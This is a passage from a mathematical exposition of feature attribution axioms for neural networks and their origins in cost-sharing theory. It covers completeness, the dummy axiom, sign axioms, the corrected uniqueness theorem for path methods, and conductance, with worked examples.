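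Moulin and Vohra also consider the axiom that if only one agent affects the cost, that agent pays all of it. They show that this axiom, which looks weaker than the dummy axiom, is equivalent to it for additive methods with non-negative shares and demands in whole units. Any such method is a weighted average of rules that raise the demands in steps and charge each step to one agent. Consider a step that raises Ann's demand, and a cost that jumps from 0 to 1 when her demand reaches the new level. Only Ann affects this cost, so she must pay for the step. Agents therefore pay only for increases in their own demand. Increases in a dummy's demand don't change the cost, so a dummy pays nothing.

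Another worry is that the dummy axiom concerns only the formula. Suppose a flood model takes rainfall and river level as inputs but uses only the river level. The axiom requires rainfall's share to be zero, even if heavy rain made the river rise. Someone asking about causes might prefer a method that violates the axiom. *Causal Integrated Gradients* checks each of the 2017 axioms for its causal paths and finds that some hold only under extra conditions on the causal structure and that one fails.

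If $f$ and $g$ have the same partial derivative with respect to $x_i$, then $f - g$ does not depend on $x_i$, so by linearity and the dummy axiom $x_i$ gets the same contribution from both functions. As Lundstrom and colleagues observe, the contribution of $x_i$ can therefore depend on the function only through $\partial_i f$, which path methods integrate. For an additively separable function, additivity, dummy and completeness determine the contributions uniquely. The other variables get zero from each one-variable term $f_i(x_i)$, so $x_i$ gets the term's whole change, $f_i(s_i) - f_i(r_i)$.

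### A local version of the dummy axiom

A function may depend on a variable in some regions and not in others. Sun and Sundararajan therefore state a stronger axiom, which requires $z_i = 0$ if $f$ does not depend on $x_i$ anywhere in the box between $r$ and $s$. The box contains all points where each variable lies between its starting and final values. A monotone route never leaves the box, so the one-line proof still works. A route that leaves it can pass through regions where $f$ depends on $x_i$.

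Subtracting two cost-sharing answers breaks the local axiom. Take the bill $y \cdot \min(x, 1)$, which stops depending on $x$ once $x$ reaches 1. Let $x$ rise from 1 to 2 while $y$ stays at 1. The bill does not change, and $x$ has no effect on it anywhere between the two settings. But subtracting the Aumann-Shapley shares gives $-\tfrac14$ to $x$ and $\tfrac14$ to $y$. This happens because the straight line from zero to the final values passes $x = 1$ halfway along, while the line from zero to the starting values reaches it only at the end.

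For a polynomial, the local axiom adds nothing if every variable changes, because a polynomial that does not depend on $x_i$ in a box of positive volume does not depend on it anywhere. The axiom matters more for a ReLU network, whose output can depend on an input in one region but not in another.

The local axiom also implies that a variable that does not change gets zero, since the box has no width in that variable's direction. With an all-black baseline, the black pixels of a photograph do not change, so every monotone path method gives them zero. Lundstrom and colleagues note that this is a problem if those pixels help a network to identify a blackbird. They mention a tutorial that averages the results for a black and a white baseline. The average divides a different change, and the axiom still holds for each baseline separately.

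### Sensitivity(a) when only one variable changes

Sundararajan and colleagues introduced sensitivity(a) to exclude methods that use only the gradient at the input. If $r$ and $s$ differ in one variable and $f(r) \neq f(s)$, that variable must get a non-zero contribution. The gradient method violates this axiom on the function $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$. The output rises by 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 2, but the gradient at $x = 2$ is 0, so the method gives $x$ a contribution of 0. Between 0 and 2, the derivative is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so its average is ½. Multiplying this average by the change of 2 in $x$ gives the correct contribution of 1.

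Two other methods, deconvolutional networks and guided backpropagation, fail for a related reason. They send a signal back from the output towards the inputs but block it at some ReLUs. Sundararajan and colleagues use the network

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big).$$

If $x_1$ is 3 and $x_2$ rises from 0 to 1, the output falls from 2 to 1. But both methods attribute zero to $x_2$, because the signal reaching $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ is negative and they block negative signals there.

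On a monotone path, a variable with equal starting and final values stays constant, so its velocity and its contribution are both zero. If only one variable changes, then by completeness its contribution equals the entire change in the function, which is non-zero by assumption. This is a stronger result than sensitivity(a), which requires only that the contribution be non-zero, even if its size or sign is wrong.

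Sundararajan and colleagues wrote that completeness implies sensitivity(a), but the argument also needs the unchanged variables to get zero. Lundstrom and colleagues corrected the claim: the implication holds for monotone path methods but not for path methods in general. A small example shows what can go wrong. Let $f = x_1(1 - x_2)$, and think of $x_1$ as a machine's power switch and $x_2$ as its brake. The machine starts with the power and the brake off, $(0, 0)$, and ends with the power on and the brake off, $(1, 0)$. Suppose that the route applies the brake, turns on the power and then releases the brake:

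| Leg of the route | What moves | Value of $f$ | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) → (0, 1) | $x_2$ | stays at 0 | 0 to $x_2$ |
| (0, 1) → (1, 1) | $x_1$ | stays at 0 | 0 to $x_1$ |
| (1, 1) → (1, 0) | $x_2$ | rises from 0 to 1 | 1 to $x_2$ |

The credits sum to 1, as completeness requires. But $x_1$, the only variable that changed overall, gets 0, and $x_2$ gets 1 although it ended where it started. The method also satisfies linearity and the global dummy axiom. It violates the local dummy axiom because the route leaves the box between $r$ and $s$, which here is the line segment from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 0)$.

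*Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) repeats the mistaken claim that a path method satisfies sensitivity whatever its path. It also states the axiom more broadly, requiring that every input on which the model depends get a non-zero contribution. Even the straight-line method fails that version. For example, if $f = (2x - 1)^2 + y$ and both variables go from 0 to 1, the term in $x$ starts and ends at 1, so $x$ gets zero even though the function depends on it.

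Non-monotone routes occur in practice. One way to measure the importance of units inside a network is to treat the units in one layer as inputs to the rest of the network. When the network's own inputs move along a straight line, the value of an internal unit may rise and then fall. Lundstrom and colleagues point out that conductance, a measure of unit importance from 2018, is a path method that can have such routes. A unit with the same value at both ends of its route can therefore get a non-zero contribution.

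### Two changes to the axioms that produce contradictions

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, argue that completeness and the dummy axiom are too restrictive, and keep only linearity. They call the dummy axiom "sensitivity", so their results do not concern sensitivity(a).

Completeness needs a starting point. Suppose we required the contributions to sum to $f(s)$ itself, and let $f$ be the constant function 5. No variable affects $f$, so the dummy axiom gives every variable zero, but the contributions would have to sum to 5. With a starting point $r$, they only have to sum to $f(s) - f(r) = 0$, so there is no contradiction. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline at which the network's output is close to zero. The contributions still divide the difference $f(s) - f(r)$, but this is then almost equal to $f(s)$, so users can read them as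 dividing the output itself.

Their other result concerns a local dummy axiom, which gives $x_i$ zero whenever the function does not depend on $x_i$ within some fixed distance $\delta$ of the input. Taimeskhanov and Garreau use a function that jumps from 0 to 1, but $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ also works. If $x$ starts at 0 and ends more than $\delta$ above 1, the function is flat within $\delta$ of the final value, so the axiom requires a contribution of 0, while completeness requires 1. The gradient method has the same flaw, because it also depends only on the function near the input.

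They conclude that a local dummy axiom is hard to formulate. But Sun and Sundararajan's version avoids the contradiction because it requires the function to be flat across the whole box between $r$ and $s$, and the function above is not flat on the box from 0 to 2.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau object more broadly that linearity, completeness and the dummy axiom force all methods towards much the same answer. These axioms determine how to divide the change in any linear function. If we approximate $f$ by a linear function at some point, every method that satisfies the axioms therefore agrees on the linear part, and methods can differ only on the remainder. In the import example, though, the linear approximation at the starting values accounts for 47 of the 86, and the methods disagree about the remaining 39.

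They do prove a bound on how the remainder is divided, in terms of how strongly $f$ curves, but the proof assumes that functions with nearly equal values get nearly equal contributions. The Shapley-Shubik method meets this condition because it uses only the function's values at the corners of the box, but the straight-line method does not meet it. For example, suppose $f = \varepsilon \sin((x - y)/\varepsilon)$ and both variables go from 0 to 1. The function never exceeds $\varepsilon$ in size, but its slopes in $x$ and $y$ are 1 and −1 along the diagonal, so the contributions are 1 and −1 however small $\varepsilon$ is. The bound therefore does not apply to integrated gradients, the best-known method in this literature.

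### Implementation invariance

Implementation invariance requires two networks that give equal outputs for every input to get the same contributions, even if they compute those outputs differently. Path methods satisfy it when the function's partial derivatives exist along the path, because they use only those derivatives. Cost-sharing theory has no separate axiom for this because its methods take the cost function itself as given.

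Sundararajan and colleagues argue that a network's internal details should not affect how credit for its output is divided among its inputs. A network may have more parameters than it needs, so two training runs can arrive at different parameters but the same function, and it would be odd if the explanations then differed.

They found that two popular methods, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), break this axiom. Both pass the output score back through the network layer by layer. As the 2017 paper describes them, they avoid flat regions by replacing derivatives with discrete slopes, such as the change in a unit's output divided by the change in its input between the baseline and the input being explained. The paper tests them on two networks:

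$$A = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big), \qquad B = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big).$$

The networks differ only in where they subtract the 1, and their outputs are always equal. If $x_1$ is below 1, both outputs are zero. Otherwise, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1$ equals $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1)$.

Let the inputs go from $(0, 0)$ to $(3, 1)$, which raises the output from 0 to 1. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule multiplies the discrete slope of the last ReLU by the change that each input contributes to the number entering it. In network $A$, that number goes from −1 to 1, so the slope is ½, and the two inputs contribute changes of 3 and −1. In network $B$, it goes from 0 to 1, so the slope is 1, and the inputs contribute changes of 2 and −1.

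| Method | Network | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT (Rescale rule) | $A$ | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale rule) | $B$ | 2 | −1 |
| Straight-line path | $A$ or $B$ | 1.5 | −0.5 |

Sundararajan and colleagues report that LRP also treats the two networks differently. They explain the failures by saying that the chain rule, which makes derivatives independent of the intermediate steps, does not hold for discrete slopes. But it does hold in the formula they print, which has a single intermediate quantity whose changes cancel when we multiply the slopes. The failures arise when a unit combines several inputs, as the last ReLU does here. A single slope then applies to all of them, and its value depends on where the network subtracts the 1.

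Whether a method is independent of implementation also depends on its version. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, one variant of LRP equals gradient times input on ReLU networks without constant terms. On those networks the variant is therefore independent of implementation, as the gradient is. The survey also notes that DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule approaches integrated gradients as the steps in the input become small.

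Implementation invariance is in tension with the sub-process argument for additivity. That argument relies on how a system is built, but an implementation-invariant method depends only on the function, so it must treat a sum of two real bills the same way as a sum produced by algebraic rearrangement. Additivity must therefore apply to every such rearrangement or to none.

### The sign axioms

Conditional nonnegativity applies when $f$ never falls as $x_i$ rises, anywhere in the box between $r$ and $s$. The contribution of $x_i$ must then be at least zero if $x_i$ went up, and at most zero if it went down. Monotone routes satisfy the axiom because the partial derivative is never negative and the velocity of $x_i$ is never opposite in sign to its overall change, so their product isn't either. Sun and Sundararajan justify the axiom by saying that it prevents counterintuitive signs. For example,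 if buying more can never reduce a firm's spending, and the firm bought more, the method should not attribute a saving to the quantity.

Lundstrom and colleagues use non-decreasing positivity, which considers all the variables at once. It requires that no contribution be negative if $f$ never falls along any monotone path from $r$ to $s$. This corresponds to the ban on negative shares in cost sharing. When $f$ meets this condition, moving any one variable towards its final value never lowers $f$, so every variable's integrand is non-negative along a monotone path.

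For functions with continuous partial derivatives, the two sign axioms are equivalent given additivity and the dummy axiom. Conditional nonnegativity implies non-decreasing positivity if we apply it to the variables one at a time, using $-f$ for those that fall. For the converse, we suppose that $x_i$ rises and $f$ never falls as it does, but that $f$ may fall as other variables move. We can add a linear function of those other variables that is steep enough that the sum never falls on the way to $s$. Non-decreasing positivity then gives $x_i$ a non-negative contribution to the sum. The added function does not depend on $x_i$, so the contribution of $x_i$ to $f$ is the same. If $x_i$ falls instead, the same argument applies to $-f$.

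Lundstrom and colleagues apply the route through the brake to $x_1 x_2$, where it breaks both axioms. The product is zero everywhere on the segment from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 0)$, so it never falls there. But the route gives 1 to $x_1$, which rises while $x_2$ is 1, and −1 to $x_2$, which then returns to 0. Subtracting two cost-sharing answers also fails. For the capped bill $y \cdot \min(x, 1)$, it gave $-\tfrac14$ to $x$, although $x$ rose and a higher $x$ never lowers the bill.

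Together with additivity and the dummy axiom, either sign axiom also gives zero to a variable that does not change. The variable's contributions to $f$ and to $-f$ must both be non-negative, and they sum to zero, so both are zero. Completeness then implies sensitivity(a), so the sign axioms supply what the 2017 argument lacked.

Very few networks rise with every input across the whole box, but linearity lets us apply non-decreasing positivity to the others too, because we can again add a steep linear function, whose own contributions the other axioms determine. The sign axioms do not restrict how a contribution changes when a variable moves further. Sun and Sundararajan list a separate monotonicity axiom for this: if $f$ never falls as $x_i$ rises, a higher final value of $x_i$ should not reduce the contribution of $x_i$.

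The straight-line method can break that axiom while satisfying both sign axioms. Two resistors in parallel have a combined resistance of $xy/(x + y)$, which never falls as $x$ rises. If both resistances go from 0 to 1, each contributes 0.25. If $x$ goes to 3 instead and $y$ still goes to 1, the combined resistance ends at 0.75 rather than 0.5, but the contribution of $x$ drops to 0.1875.

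## Why methods that satisfy these axioms are averages of path methods

One can show in a few lines that monotone path methods satisfy completeness, additivity and the dummy axiom. Conversely, in cost sharing, any method that satisfies these axioms and never charges anyone a negative amount is an average of monotone path methods, even if it is defined without paths or derivatives.

### The theorem for shared costs

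Friedman used this result in a 1999 working paper, and the article of 2004 proves it directly. The theorem places conditions on both the costs and the shares. The cost function $C$ must have continuous partial derivatives, must never fall as a demand rises, and must be zero when nobody demands anything. The shares must be non-negative and must sum to $C(s)$, where $s$ is the list of demands. Under these conditions, a method is additive and satisfies the dummy axiom exactly when, for each $s$, there is a probability distribution $\mu_s$ over monotone paths from 0 to $s$ such that

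$$z_i(C) = \int \left( \int_0^1 \partial_i C(\gamma(t))\,\gamma_i'(t)\,dt \right) d\mu_s(\gamma)$$

for every agent $i$ and every cost function $C$. The inner integral is the agent's share along one path, and the outer integral averages over paths.

The distribution has to be the same for every cost function, but it can differ from one list of demands to another, because none of the axioms relates different lists. For example, a method could use the straight line when total demand is below 100 units and switch the agents one at a time when it is higher.

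### A flow on a grid

It is easiest to see why the theorem holds when goods come in whole units, the case that Moulin and Vohra study. The possible combinations of demands, from zero up to full demand, then form a grid of points, with an arrow from one point to another if the second has one more unit of one good. A unit flow sends one litre of water along the arrows from the zero corner to the full-demand corner. The water may divide and merge, but none may leak out on the way.

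For each arrow, we also choose fractions that divide the rise in cost along it among the agents. An agent's share of a bill is then the sum, over all arrows, of the rise in cost along the arrow times the amount of water on it times the agent's fraction. Any flow and any fractions give an additive method with non-negative shares, and Moulin and Vohra prove that every such method has this form.

Suppose that Ann orders two deliveries and Bob orders one, and write $(2, 1)$ for the full order. Two test bills are enough to identify an unknown method that satisfies the axioms.

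The first is a call-out fee of 1, due as soon as anyone orders anything. This cost rises only on the two arrows that leave $(0, 0)$, so Bob's share equals the amount of water on his arrow out of that corner. The second is a surcharge of 1, due only on the full order. Bob's share equals the amount of water on his arrow into $(2, 1)$. If the method charges Bob ½ of the fee and ¼ of the surcharge, these two shares determine the rest of the flow, because the water entering each point must also leave it.

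We can now divide any other bill. Let one delivery cost 4 for Ann alone and 5 for Bob alone, let Ann's two deliveries cost 6, one delivery each cost 7, and the full order cost 13:

| Arrow | Water | Rise in cost | Who pays | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) → (1, 0) | ½ | 4 | Ann | 2 |
| (0, 0) → (0, 1) | ½ | 5 | Bob | 2.5 |
| (1, 0) → (2, 0) | ¼ | 2 | Ann | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) → (1, 1) | ¼ | 3 | Bob | 0.75 |
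| (0, 1) → (1, 1) | ½ | 2 | Ann | 1 |
| (2, 0) → (2, 1) | ¼ | 7 | Bob | 1.75 |
| (1, 1) → (2, 1) | ¾ | 6 | Ann | 4.5 |

Ann pays 8 and Bob pays 5. The same flow is a mixture of three routes. Bob's delivery comes first on the route with weight ½, between Ann's two deliveries on a route with weight ¼, and last on the other route with weight ¼. His delivery adds 5, 3 and 7 to the cost on these routes, respectively, and the weighted average is again 5.

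### Why the flow exists and who pays

The proof that there is always a flow begins with step bills, which are 0 at some grid points and 1 at the others, like the fee and the surcharge. Any non-decreasing bill is a sum of multiples of step bills. The bill for Ann and Bob has the levels 4, 5, 6, 7 and 13, so it is 4 times the call-out fee, plus three step bills that start where the cost reaches 5, 6 and 7, plus 6 times the surcharge. By additivity, a method's shares for step bills determine its shares for every other bill.

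If one step bill charges 1 on a set of points $D_1$ and another on $D_2$, their sum equals the step bill for $D_1 \cup D_2$ plus the one for $D_1 \cap D_2$. By additivity, each agent's shares of these four bills satisfy the same equation. Moulin and Vohra deduce that each agent has a fixed number at every grid point, possibly negative, and that the agent's share of a step bill is the sum of these numbers over the points where the bill charges 1.

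The proof then treats each agent's positive numbers as demands for water and the negative ones as supplies. Arrows lead only to points higher on the grid, so each point that needs water must get it from lower points. Hall's marriage theorem gives the condition for matching every member of one group to a suitable partner in another. By this condition, the supplies are sufficient when the agent's share of every step bill is non-negative, so the ban on negative shares ensures that a flow exists. By completeness, the agents' flows add up to one litre.

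The dummy axiom determines how each arrow's charge is split. Without it, other splits are possible. The proportional method, for example, charges Ann ⅔ and Bob ⅓ on every arrow, regardless of whose delivery it adds. But if a bill jumps only when Ann's order goes up, Bob has no influence on it, so the axiom says he must pay nothing on the arrows that raise her order and carry water. The person whose order goes up therefore pays the full charge on that arrow.

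The last step is to split the flow into routes. We follow the water along one route from the zero corner to the full order, and subtract from each arrow on it the amount carried by the arrow with the least water. This empties at least one arrow and leaves a smaller flow, so repeating it removes all the water in finitely many steps. Moulin and Vohra credit the resulting theorem for whole units to Y. T. Wang, who published it in 1999.

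The method determines the flow, but it does not always determine the weights on the routes. Suppose Ann and Bob each order two deliveries. An equal mixture of the routes Ann-Bob-Ann-Bob and Bob-Ann-Bob-Ann puts the same flow on every arrow as an equal mixture of Ann-Bob-Bob-Ann and Bob-Ann-Ann-Bob. All four routes pass through $(1, 1)$, and swapping the second halves of the first two routes there gives the other two without changing the flow. The two mixtures therefore divide every bill the same way.

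Demands that vary continuously can be handled by making the grid finer and finer. The rise in cost along a short arrow is then close to the partial derivative times the arrow's length, so the charges along a route approach the integral that defines a path method. The weights on the grid routes approach a probability distribution over monotone paths. This is only a sketch, but it depends on the lengths of the routes staying bounded as the grid becomes finer. They do, because a monotone path cannot be longer than the sum of the changes in the variables.

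### What went wrong in the move to neural networks

In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues stated that path methods are the only methods that satisfy completeness, linearity, the dummy axiom and implementation invariance, citing Friedman for the proof.

Cost sharing fixes the starting values at zero, but we can allow for other starting values by moving the zero point of each variable. The larger difference is that a network's output can fall, so contributions may have to be negative, and none of the four axioms limits when they can be. In the grid proof, the ban on negative shares guaranteed a flow.

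A route with a loop in it shows the consequence. Let $f = x_1x_2$, with both variables going from 0 to 1, and suppose that the route goes once around the unit square before it follows the diagonal:

| Leg of the route | What moves | Credit to $x_1$ | Credit to $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) → (1, 0) | $x_1$ rises while $x_2 = 0$ | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) → (1, 1) | $x_2$ rises while $x_1 = 1$ | 0 | 1 |
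| (1, 1) → (0, 1) | $x_1$ falls while $x_2 = 1$ | −1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) → (0, 0) | $x_2$ falls while $x_1 = 0$ | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0) → (1, 1) | both rise together | ½ | ½ |
| Total | | −½ | 3/2 |

The contributions sum to 1, as they should. But $x_1$ gets a negative contribution, even though it increased and $f$ never decreases as either variable increases. No average of monotone path methods can give this result, because neither contribution to $x_1x_2$ is negative on a monotone path. Yet the method satisfies linearity and the other three axioms.

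Each additional loop makes the split more uneven. A path that loops $k$ times gives $\tfrac12 - k$ to $x_1$ and $\tfrac12 + k$ to $x_2$, and reversing the loops swaps the two amounts. By averaging these paths, we can give $x_1$ any amount. The 2017 axioms therefore allow any division of the change in a simple product.

Whether the loop refutes the 2017 claim depends on what counts as a path method. Sundararajan and colleagues introduce path methods with routes that move monotonically between the two points, but their formal definition allows any smooth route, including the loop if it slows to a halt at each corner. If only monotone routes count, the claim is false, because the loop method satisfies the axioms without being a path method. If all smooth routes count, the loop is not a counterexample, but the theorem they cite does not prove the claim.

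The claim also fails on both readings because it leaves out averages of path methods. The Shapley-Shubik method satisfies all four axioms, but no single route, even one that reverses, gives its contributions. The method gives each edge of the square a weight of one half, and a route can only travel along an edge a whole number of times. Sundararajan and colleagues themselves remark that averaging over several paths gives further methods that satisfy their axioms.

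*Path Choice Matters for Clear Attribution in Path Methods* (2024) still repeats the uncorrected claim. It credits Friedman with proving that the path method is the only one to satisfy completeness, additivity and the dummy axiom, and does not mention the conditions on costs and shares.

### The repair

Lundstrom and colleagues corrected the theorem in 2022 by adding non-decreasing positivity, the sign axiom that the loop violates. Their theorem applies to real-analytic functions, which equal a power series near every point. Examples include polynomials and networks built from softplus functions. For real-analytic functions, a method satisfies completeness, linearity, the dummy axiom and non-decreasing positivity if and only if it is an average of monotone path methods. As before, the weights may depend on $r$ and $s$ but not on the function.

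The idea of the proof is to turn any function into something like a cost function. Suppose for simplicity that every variable rises. The partial derivatives of $f$ are bounded on the box between $r$ and $s$, so for some constant $K$ none of them is below $-K$. The function

$$g = f + K(x_1 + \dots + x_n)$$

therefore never falls in the box, and by non-decreasing positivity all contributions to $g$ are non-negative. On functions of this kind the method acts as a cost-sharing method, so the theorem for shared costs provides a distribution over monotone paths. The added linear function does no harm. Linearity, completeness and the dummy axiom give $x_i$ exactly $K(s_i - r_i)$ from it, and so does every path method. Subtracting this amount from both sides shows that the same average of paths gives the contributions to $f$.

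The cost-sharing theorem applies to methods that can divide every smooth cost, but our method may be defined only for analytic functions. Suppose the partial derivatives of two functions $g$ and $h$ with respect to $x_i$ never differ by more than $\varepsilon$ in the box. Then $g - h + \varepsilon x_i$ and $h - g + \varepsilon x_i$ never fall as $x_i$ rises, so by non-decreasing positivity the contributions of $x_i$ to $g$ and $h$ differ by at most $\varepsilon|s_i - r_i|$. Therefore, if we approximate a smooth cost and its derivatives more and more closely by polynomials, the contributions to the polynomials approach a limit.

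For example, when both controls of the machine with a power switch and a brake, $f = x_1(1 - x_2)$, go from off to on, the output starts and ends at 0, but it falls as the brake goes on. Adding $x_1 + x_2$ gives a function that never falls in the unit square and rises by 2. The straight-line path attributes 1.5 of this rise to the power and 0.5 to the brake. Subtracting the added terms' contributions, 1 for each input, leaves 0.5 for the power and −0.5 for the brake in $f$. So the repaired theorem still allows negative contributions, but only when the function can fall on the way to its final value.

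ReLU networks are not analytic everywhere, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn explain that each finite network is analytic except on a boundary of zero volume, where some unit switches on or off. The method's treatment of analytic functions, together with the four axioms, determines the weights on the routes. The same weights give the method's contributions for a ReLU network, provided that the method assigns contributions to that network and that almost every route spends no time on the boundary.

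For $\max(x_1, x_2)$, the second condition excludes the straight line from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$. A route that bows below this line meets the condition and attributes the whole change to $x_1$, while one that bows above it attributes the whole change to $x_2$.

### The conjecture about routes that reverse

Lundstrom and colleagues conjectured that, without non-decreasing positivity, any method that satisfies completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom is still an average of path methods, though the paths need not be monotone. Nobody seems to have published a proof or a refutation, and the main text of Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's 2025 paper restates the repaired theorem without returning to the conjecture. Existing mathematics settles much of the question, and the answer depends on how long the paths may be.

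Under non-decreasing positivity, the contribution of $x_i$ cannot exceed $|s_i - r_i|$ times the largest absolute value of $\partial_i f$ in the box. Suppose we drop the axiom but keep a weaker bound, with some other constant in place of $|s_i - r_i|$. The contribution of $x_i$ depends on the function only through $\partial_i f$, so by the Riesz representation theorem it equals an integral of $\partial_i f$ with fixed weights, some of which may be negative. The weights for all the variables together describe a current with a strength and a direction. Completeness means that this current has one source, at $r$, and one sink, at $s$.

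*Smirnov-decompositions of vector fields* (Rodríguez-Arenas and Wengenroth, 2024) gives streamlined proofs of theorems from 1993 by Stanislav Smirnov. One of these theorems implies that a current of this kind is an average of curves of bounded length, much as a flow on a grid splits into routes. The curves may not run from $r$ to $s$, but we can join both ends of each curve to $r$ with straight lines. On average these lines cancel, except for one line between $r$ and $s$. The method is therefore the straight-line method plus an average of loops. So the conjecture holds for every method with such a bound, if we also allow routes that are Lipschitz but not smooth.

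Without the bound, it can fail. Let both variables go from 0 to 1, and start from the straight-line contributions. Add

$$\partial_2 f(1, 0) - \partial_2 f(0, 0)$$

to the contribution of $x_1$, and subtract the same amount from that of $x_2$. The new rule is linear and complete. If $f$ does not depend on $x_1$, the two derivatives are equal, and if it does not depend on $x_2$, both are zero, so the rule satisfies the dummy axiom too.

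When the rule is applied to $f = x_1 \sin(kx_2)$, the adjustment equals $k$. But $|\partial_1 f|$ never exceeds 1, so $x_1$ contributes at most $L$ along a route of length $L$. Therefore, no average over routes with a finite average length can match the rule for every $k$.

We can approach the rule with a path that circles a thin strip of height $h$ along the bottom of the square $1/h$ times, letting $h$ shrink to zero. The path's length then grows without limit. If an average may include ever longer paths, so that their average length is infinite, a suitable average reproduces the rule for analytic functions. The example therefore refutes the conjecture only for averages whose paths have a finite average length.

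### Hidden units and conductance

Routes that reverse also matter for conductance, the measure of how important a network's hidden units are. Let $h_1, \dots, h_m$ be the values of the units in one layer, $h(t)$ the route they follow as the network's inputs move along a straight line, and $G$ the function that computes the output from them. The conductance of unit $j$, as Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan defined it in 2018, is

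$$\int_0^1 \partial_j G(h(t))\,h_j'(t)\,dt.$$

This is a path method for $G$. If the inputs affect the output only through that layer, the conductances of its units sum to the total change in the output. However, the path can no longer be chosen freely. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) derives contributions of hidden units in the same way, and notes that a straight line in the inputs becomes a curve in the hidden values because the relation between them is nonlinear.

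In the first hidden layer of an ordinary ReLU network, the route is still monotone. Each unit applies ReLU to a linear function of the inputs, and a linear function cannot reverse along a straight line. From the second hidden layer on, reversals are possible. Let a single input $x$ go from 0 to 2, and consider two units in the second layer,

$$u = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1)\big), \qquad v = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1)\big).$$

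Let the output be the smaller of $u$ and $v$, which a further layer can compute as $u - \mathrm{ReLU}(u - v)$. While $x$ goes from 0 to 1, $u$ rises to 1 and $v$ stays at 0, so the output stays at 0. Then $u$ falls back to 0 while $v$ rises to 1. The output equals $v$ as it rises to ½, then equals $u$ as it falls from ½ to 0, so the conductance of $v$ is ½ and that of $u$ is −½.

The smaller of two numbers never falls when either rises, and $u$ ends where it started. On a monotone route, $u$ would stay at 0, and both units would get zero. Conductance therefore violates non-decreasing positivity when we treat the hidden units as the variables. The repaired theorem does not cover conductance, although conductance satisfies completeness, linearity in $G$ and the dummy axiom.

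This doesn't clearly count against conductance, because the fall in $u$ did lower the output as the input moved. We could avoid the negative value by moving the hidden units themselves along a straight line, but that line passes through settings with $u = 0$ and $v$ between 0 and 1, which no value of $x$ produces. A user has to choose between a path that the network can follow and one that satisfies the sign axiom.

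Many researchers use neither. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) describes conductance as arguably the most principled way to apply integrated gradients inside a network, but its experiments use a variant. The variant moves one unit at a time from a reference value to its actual value, while the network otherwise processes the actual input. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the exact integral is the change in output from resetting that unit alone. If the output is $uv$ and both units have reference value 0 and actual value 1, each unit gets 1, so the total is 2, although the output changes by only 1.

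*Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* describes the same problem for pathways through a network. Removing each pathway in turn counts a product of two pathways twice, and keeping only one pathway at a time never counts it. For this product, each pathway's contribution along the straight line is the average of the effect of removing it and the effect of keeping only it, so the contributions add up to the correct total.

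The correct total may not matter to someone who only wants to find the most important units. Arora and colleagues looked for the units in a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, that make verbs agree with their subjects. They ranked the units by their scores, replaced the activity of the lower-ranked ones with its average, and checked whether the model still scored the right verb above the wrong one. RelP takes one gradient through a version of the network in which linear operations replace the nonlinear ones. It beat their variant of integrated gradients in almost every setting, although the variant used ten gradient evaluations. They did not test conductance, so the result applies to the variant and not to the path method itself.

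## How much the answer depends on the path

Any average of monotone path methods satisfies the axioms so far. How much these methods' results differ depends on the function, and for some functions they all give the same result.

These are the additively separable functions, $f = f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_n(x_n)$. For them, additivity, the dummy axiom and completeness fix each contribution at $f_i(s_i) - f_i(r_i)$. The proof, which Sun and Sundararajan also give, does not use paths, so it applies to every method that satisfies these axioms, even one whose paths contain loops.

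### Two paths differ by the interaction between them

Suppose two variables interact and both rise. Consider a tiny rectangle with its lower left corner at $(a, b)$, width $h$ and height $k$. A path that follows the bottom and then the right side raises $x_1$ first, and credits $x_2$ with $f(a+h, b+k) - f(a+h, b)$. A path that follows the left side and then the top raises $x_2$ first, and credits it with $f(a, b+k) - f(a, b)$. The first path therefore credits $x_2$ with about $\partial_{12} f \cdot hk$ more than the second, where $\partial_{12} f$ is the mixed partial derivative, the rate at which the effect of $x_2$ changes as $x_1$ rises.

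We can turn any monotone path into any other by pushing it across such rectangles one at a time. If one path runs below the other and $A$ is the region between them, adding up the rectangles gives

$$z_2(\text{lower path}) - z_2(\text{upper path}) = \iint_A \partial_{12} f \,dx_1\,dx_2.$$

This is Green's theorem, the two-dimensional case of Stokes' theorem, which Sun and Sundararajan use to compare path methods. The contributions add up to the same total along both paths, so those of $x_1$ differ by the same amount in the other direction. If the paths cross, the regions where they have swapped sides count with the opposite sign.

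Two paths give different attributions only if the variables interact somewhere between the paths, and the difference equals the total interaction in that region. When each variable strengthens the other's effect, the one that rises later is credited with more of the change, because the other has already risen.

For $f = x_1x_2$, with both variables going from 0 to 1, the mixed partial derivative is 1 everywhere, and the contribution of $x_1$ is the area under the path. A monotone path can have any area from 0 to 1 under it, so an analyst who chooses the path can give $x_1$ any share of the change, from none to all.

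The function $x_1^2x_2$ is more interesting because its interaction is uneven. With both variables again going from 0 to 1, the contributions are:

| Path | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ moves first | 0 | 1 |
| $x_2$ moves first | 1 | 0 |
| Average of the two orders | ½ | ½ |
| Straight line | ⅔ | ⅓ |

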